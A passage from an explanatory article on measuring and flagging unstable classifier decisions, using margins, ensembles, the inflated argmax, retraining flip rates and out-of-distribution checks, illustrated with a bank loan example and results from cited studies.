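| MRPC, BERT | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.884 | 0.893 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.674 | 0.686 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 0.763 | 0.777 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.631 | 0.661 | 0.727 | 0.730 |
| Bank, T0 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| Adult, T0 | 0.728 | 0.734 | 0.869 | 0.865 |

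They conclude that the margin alone consistently does worse than a score that also uses nearby inputs. However, the differences are very small, and on Adult the margin of ten models did slightly better than that score. The largest difference at any ensemble size was 0.034, for five BERT models on MRPC. Using ten models instead of one raised the margin's correlation by 0.07 to 0.14.

The sensitivity penalty alone was a weaker predictor than the margin on Bank and Adult, where its correlations were 0.67 and 0.63 with ten models, but it nearly matched the margin on the text tasks. Cases with a small margin often have a large penalty too, which may be why combining the two adds so little. Hamman and colleagues' local stability, calculated for one fixed class, did worse than both the full score and the margin, and its correlation on Adult was close to zero.

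Computing the penalty also requires running each model once more for every nearby point, and these results give the bank little reason to do so if it already has several models.

### Returning more than one class

Even a very stable ensemble has to draw a line somewhere. If its probability for an applicant is 0.501, a tiny change in the training data can reverse the decision. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, avoid this by letting the classifier return several classes when the lead is small. ("Argmax" is the usual rule of choosing the class with the highest probability.)

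Their rule has a tolerance, ε. It returns every class that could lead by at least ε/√2 after the probabilities change by a distance of less than ε. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Soloff and colleagues prove that the rule returns a single class exactly when the margin is at least ε/√2. If ε is 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.071. Applicant A from the first section, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, has a margin of 0.05, so the rule would return both "approve" and "refer".

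With two classes, the inflated argmax is the same as a simple margin threshold. With more, it can return fewer classes than a simple rule that keeps every class within 0.071 of the highest probability. For probabilities of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29, the simple rule returns all three classes and the inflated argmax returns only the first two. It excludes the third because that class would have to rise above both of the others, which takes a larger total change in the probabilities. In a simulation with random probabilities, the inflated argmax returned sets 78% as large as the simple rule's with 25 classes and 48% as large with 100.

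If two sets of probabilities are less than ε apart, the classes returned for them always overlap. Soloff and colleagues combine this with bagging, which limits how far the removal of one training example can usually move the averaged probabilities. When each model trains on a random half of the n examples and there are L classes, the share of examples whose removal would leave no class in common is at most

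(1 − 1/L) / (ε²(n − 1)).

This holds for any data, learning method and input. For a bank with 1,000 records and two classes, an ε of 0.05 gives a fairly weak limit of 20%. An ε of 0.2 lowers the limit to 1.25%, but the bank then gets both answers for every applicant with a margin below 0.14.

The formula assumes an average over every possible half of the data. Soloff and colleagues also prove a version for a limited number of models, but it adds a term that is large unless there are very many models. For ten classes and an ε of 0.05, reducing that term to one percentage point would take more than four million models.

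In practice, far fewer were enough. Soloff and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on random halves of Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training pictures. For each of 10,000 test pictures, they checked 500 removals of a single training picture each. The worst-case column gives the highest share, for any one test picture, of removals where the predictions before and after had no class in common.

| Method | Only the correct class returned | Average number of classes | Worst case |
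|---|---|---|---|
| One network, usual rule | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Bagged networks, usual rule | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Bagged networks, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Bagging made predictions for most pictures more stable, but at least one picture was so close to a tie that removing almost any training picture changed its predicted class. The inflated argmax fixed this while returning more than one class for at most 1.8% of pictures. The inflated argmax did little for a single network, because removing one training example could change the network's probabilities by much more than the tolerance. A margin cutoff of 0.035, which an ε of 0.05 implies, works only if averaging has already made these changes smaller than that.

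Overlap is a weak form of agreement. In a two-class decision, answering "approve or refuse" amounts to abstaining, yet it overlaps with every possible answer. Overlap between successive answers also doesn't guarantee that the first overlaps with the last. If the bank removes one record, "approve" may become "approve or refuse", and if it removes another, that may become "refuse". Each answer overlaps with the one before, but the applicant has gone from approval to refusal. Replacing a year's records changes thousands of examples, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far that could move the decision.

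## Using margins to flag unreliable decisions

A bank might send its low-margin decisions to a loan officer to catch those that its next model would reverse, or to catch those that are wrong. Many decisions fit both descriptions, but a flag that works well for one purpose can work badly for the other.

### Unstable decisions and wrong decisions

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers who weren't in the training data. It knows which of them repaid. It then retrains the model, and 100 of the decisions flip. Both models are 87% accurate. The table sorts the borrowers by whether the old model was right and whether the new one agreed with it.

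| Old model's decision | Borrowers | Among the 300 lowest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the new model agrees | 820 | 190 |
| Right, but the new model disagrees | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong, and the new model disagrees | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong, but the new model agrees (stable error) | 80 | 30 |

Flagging those 300 borrowers catches 80 of the 100 flips but only 70 of the old model's 130 errors. Those 70 include 30 stable errors, because a margin can be low when repayment is uncertain, even if every retrained model would make the same decision. The other 50 stable errors have larger margins, and retraining again is unlikely to reveal them.

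The best score for ordering the reviews also depends on the purpose. The score can be the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which with two classes gives the same order as its margin, or the disagreement among the ensemble's members. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) uses the fact that the entropy of the average equals the members' average entropy plus their disagreement. Ranking by disagreement alone therefore leaves out the doubt that all the members share.

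Applicants V and W from the previous section show that models can disagree more about a decision that is less likely to be wrong. All five models gave V a probability of 0.52, so they don't disagree at all. They disagree much more about W, whose average probability is 0.74. If these averages are calibrated, approving people like V is wrong 48% of the time, compared with 26% for people like W. A reviewer looking for errors should therefore start with V, but W is the better place to start when looking for decisions that could change with retraining.

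Bernardino and Aparicio simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 models and reviewed the 10% of cases with the highest scores. In all 40 settings, disagreement caught fewer errors than entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. A score that used both the average and the variation among members caught at most 3.7 points more than entropy. The simulations assume normally distributed raw scores, and trained ensembles may behave differently.

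Errors can be stable when a class is rarer in training than in use. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, trained networks on retinal scans. Scans with one condition, drusen, made up 8% of the training data but a quarter of the test data. One network recognized only 12% of the test scans with drusen, and its wrong answers on them were as resistant to small changes in the image as its other answers. Adjusting the networks' scores for how common each class was in the test data raised their average recognition rate for drusen from 14% to 53%.

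A network retrained on the same unbalanced scans would probably repeat these errors. To find such errors, the bank has to check accuracy separately for each class and follow up a random sample of its high-margin decisions.

### Setting a threshold from measured flips

To choose a threshold for flips, the bank sorts the 1,000 borrowers by the old model's margin. Suppose 40 of the 100 flips are among the 100 borrowers with the lowest margins, 40 are among the next 200, and 20 are among the remaining 700.

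| Borrowers flagged | Flips caught | Flip rate among the flagged | Flip rate among the unflagged | Extra reviews per extra flip caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 10% | – |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 6.7% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 80% | 27% | 2.9% | 5 |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 10% | – | 35 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. If an unexpected reversal costs the bank as much as ten reviews, the bank should flag the 300 borrowers with the smallest margins, but not everyone. The threshold is then the largest margin among those 300, say 0.35.

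The 2.9% is based on only 20 flips, so the true rate for this pair of models could plausibly be between 1.9% and 4.4%. Another retrained model could also give a different figure. The bank should therefore compare several retrained models, train them on new records if that is how it will update its model, and check the threshold on borrowers it didn't use to set it.

Some developers set thresholds by looking at errors instead. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* describes a network that classifies bone X-rays as normal, benign or malignant. In the best test run for each of three seeds, no wrong answer had confidence above 0.78. The paper suggests that a doctor could review every answer below 0.80, which would have caught every malignant tumour the network missed in those runs.

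That threshold is barely above the most confident error in the same data. If developers have seen 49 errors and the next is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking by confidence, it has a 2% chance of being the most confident yet. Developers also can't tell from the threshold how many answers above 0.80 would change after retraining.

### Why thresholds expire

A threshold of 0.35 applies only to the model it was set for. Retraining can change the typical size and spread of the margins, and recalibration can move cases towards or away from the cutoff. If the bank instead always flags the 30% of cases with the lowest margins, its review load stays the same, but the share of flips it catches can still change.

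In Miller and Blume's simulation, to keep the chance of a flip below 5%, a hospital would have to flag estimates up to about 23 percentage points above the treatment cutoff with 500 training patients, but only up to 8 points above it with 5,000.

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, warn that thresholds for detecting errors may also work less well after a model update. Resetting them requires experts to find a new set of failures, which is slow when failures are rare. Resetting a threshold for flips is easier, because the bank only has to compare two models' decisions and doesn't need to know who repaid.

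### Checking the decision with a changed input

Another way to look for unreliable decisions is to change the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh tested this on image networks with six mild changes, such as rotating a picture by two degrees or blurring it a little. Their consistency score is higher when more of these changes leave the predicted class the same and when the confidence moves less.

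On ordinary pictures, this score was worse than confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in every family of networks tested. For one family, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.88 for confidence. Using the score also made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

The margin bound helps explain why, since a change to the input can flip the answer only if the logit margin is no more than √2 times the distance the logits move. The margin is already known, so the test adds information about errors only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same margin. Among pictures with similar margins, the distance moved separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

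The test did help when confidence was misleading. On pictures with added noise, average confidence was 38 points higher than accuracy, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most useful change, probably because it removes some of the noise that caused the errors.

However, combining consistency with confidence worked well only when Kalita and Singh had labelled examples of similar noise. The combination raised the AUROC by 0.13 over confidence alone when they had examples of the same noise, but by 0.002 when their examples covered only other kinds of damage, such as blur.

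The score was also good at detecting pictures altered to fool the network, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the test could evade it, but in the strictest version only 6% of those attacks changed the network's answer.

Kalita and Singh also use the margin to limit the chance that a small change flips an answer. For each picture in an unlabelled sample, they find the small change that moves the raw scores (logits) furthest and multiply that distance by √2. With 99 pictures and an accepted risk of 5%, the cutoff is the 95th smallest result. A new picture of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of both having a logit margin above the cutoff and having its answer flipped by a small change.

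In 84 runs, an average of 23% of pictures passed this cutoff, and only 0.02% of all pictures passed it and then flipped. One pair of models can't give the bank the same guarantee for retraining, because a third model's scores might differ by more.

The evidence for asking again is stronger for language models. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PRESENT*, gave 7,000 multiple-choice questions to two groups of five language models, one with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and the other with models of 14 to 32 billion. They called a question disputed if at most three of the five models agreed. They asked each disputed question twice more, once with only the two leading answers and once with all the answers in reverse order.

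The table gives the share of original answers that were correct. High confidence means at or above the group's median confidence on disputed questions, which was 0.982 for the smaller models and 0.998 for the larger ones.

| Original confidence | Answer after asking again | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Same both times | 64.3% | 61.5% |
| High | Changed at least once | 36.4% | 34.1% |
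| Low | Same both times | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Low | Changed at least once | 24.5% | 26.6% |

Among the smaller models, a confident answer that changed was less likely to be right than an unconfident one that stayed the same. Half of the smaller models' answers to these questions had a confidence of at least 0.982, but a model picked at random was right only 40% of the time. Asking again therefore helped when confidence was too high, as it had in the image tests. Even so, more than a third of the confident answers that stayed the same were wrong.

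The new answers raised the smaller models' combined accuracy on all the questions from 80.3% to 81.5%. Repeating the disputed questions unchanged raised it by only about 0.4 points, so most of the benefit came from changing how the questions were presented. The models read 60% more text and wrote 32% more. Asking again made almost no difference on questions where all five models already agreed.

### Choosing between the old and new model

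Once the bank has a new model, it can also use confidence to decide whether to follow the new model or the old one. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) describes a method that keeps both models and uses the new one's answer only if the new model is more confident. If the old model approves an applicant with a confidence of 0.70 and the new one refuses with 0.65, the bank approves the applicant.

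They measured negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the updated system gets wrong. The rule can't add negative flips, because a correct old answer stays correct when the rule keeps it. They also tested a stricter rule that requires the new model to have both higher final confidence and higher average confidence during training.

| Dataset | New model alone | More confident model | Stricter rule | Ensembles of seven |
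|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| SVHN | 6.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| FairFace (photographs of faces) | 12.5% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Adult | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Keeping the old model for every case would eliminate negative flips, so these figures are meaningful only if the updated system is also accurate. The simple rule was more accurate than the new model alone, with 84.1% versus 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.2% versus 85.0% on Adult. The ensembles were more accurate still, at 86.9% on CIFAR-10, but both the old and new versions had to be ensembles.

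With two classes, as in a yes-or-no loan decision, choosing the more confident model gives the same decision as averaging the two models' probabilities, so the rule amounts to a two-model ensemble. In the example above, the probabilities of approval are 0.70 and 0.35, which average 0.525, so averaging also leads to approval.

Adam and colleagues prove that the simple rule is at least as accurate as the new model if the models and the rule's own output are perfectly calibrated. But better calibration didn't help when they tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one number to make its confidence more realistic. Both CIFAR-10 models were overconfident in similar ways, so scaling changed which model was more confident on only 324 test pictures. The new choice was better on 20 of them, worse on 29, and made no difference on the rest.

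The rule doubles the computation for each decision, since both models have to run. Adam and colleagues tested only one update and assumed that the old and new data came from the same population.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Large margins are least trustworthy for inputs unlike anything in the training data. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a common kind of neural network can assign almost 100% confidence to its answer far from the training data. Far enough out in a given direction, the raw scores grow roughly in proportion to the input, which pushes the margin towards 1. An applicant with an income far above any in the bank's records could therefore get a very large margin that the training data doesn't support.

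Disagreement between models is a possible alternative to the margin, because networks that agree on inputs similar to their training data may disagree on other inputs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed ensembles of separately trained networks in 2017 and found that these ensembles were less confident than single networks on unfamiliar images.

Disagreement between networks identified failures much better than low confidence did in Bennett and colleagues' test of hospital software that outlines the liver in CT scans. Experts judged 18 of the 500 test outlines to be failures. With thresholds set on other scans, low confidence identified 9 of them, while low overlap between the surfaces drawn by five networks identified all 18. The overlap check also flagged 12% of good outlines from the home hospital system and 23% from elsewhere. Because there were only 18 failures, the perfect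 detection rate is uncertain. The software already ran all five networks, so comparing their outlines took little extra computation.

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) degraded 271 brain scans. Under severe blur, disagreement among three networks trained with different seeds rose by about 31%, while a single network's confidence hardly changed. Disagreement was a good sign that a scan was degraded, but disagreement became a worse guide to which parts of the outline were wrong as the damage grew.

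The ensemble's advantage was much smaller in a classification task. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* measured a classifier's accuracy while setting aside increasing numbers of the images it was least certain about. When the image resolution changed, the score was 0.779 using one network's confidence and 0.786 using an ensemble's entropy. Single-network confidence also worked fairly well for Kalita and Singh, separating CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.89.

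How badly confidence fails as a warning of errors depends partly on the model. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compared three networks on scans where they completely failed to outline a tumour. Two had an average confidence of 0.41 to 0.46, but the third averaged about 0.98. In *The dashboard says "perfect"*, one model classified all network traffic from a later year as harmless, including attacks, with confidence above 0.99.

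Recalibrating on familiar data may not fix this. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* found that temperature scaling left an average calibration error of about 2 percentage points on eye images like those used to develop the models, but 9 to 15 points on images from elsewhere. Decision cutoffs can also fail on new data. In *MSF-DiffDet*, a cutoff for detecting forged handwriting missed 8% of forgeries in one new dataset and 41% in another.

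Disagreement is useful only if the models can differ on unfamiliar inputs. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that an efficient ensemble whose members share most of their weights behaved more like one model than a true ensemble. Another efficient design did better in a single run reported in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026). Its members disagreed 3.4 times as much on unfamiliar pictures as on familiar ones, compared with 3.2 times for an ordinary ensemble.

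A decision tree gives the same prediction for every value beyond its last split. In *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, which predicted a quantity rather than a class, disagreement among the trees in a forest hardly changed until the inputs had shifted a long way, while disagreement among neural networks changed much sooner. A bank that uses a forest should therefore also check whether an applicant's income, age and other details fall within the range of its records.

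### Comparing the costs

Using an existing model's margin takes no extra computation, but the bank must retrain the model at least once to find out which margins are safe. The table shows how many extra models the bank must train and how many times it must run a model for each decision.

| Method | Extra models trained | Model runs per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with no measured threshold | 0 | 1 |
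| Margin with a threshold from one retraining | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with one retrained model | 1 | 2 |
| Six small changes to the input | 0 | 7 |
| Ensemble of ten | 9 | 10 |

The second option is usually the best place to start. The bank uses the retrained model once, to measure flip rates at different margins, and needs only the margin after that. Comparing every case with the retrained model takes twice as much computation per decision but can catch some flips at large margins. In the chemistry tests, most flips were outside the lowest-margin tenth.

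The benefit of training more models varies by dataset. When Prastalo and Jablonka ranked molecules by disagreement and reviewed the top 30%, five networks were enough to find every flip on two of their nine datasets. On the least stable dataset, the share of flips found rose only ten percentage points when they used ten networks instead of two.

An ensemble of ten takes ten times as much compute to run as a single model, but the bank can also use the ensemble to make the decisions. Averaging the models' predictions then prevents some of the flips that a margin threshold could only flag for review.
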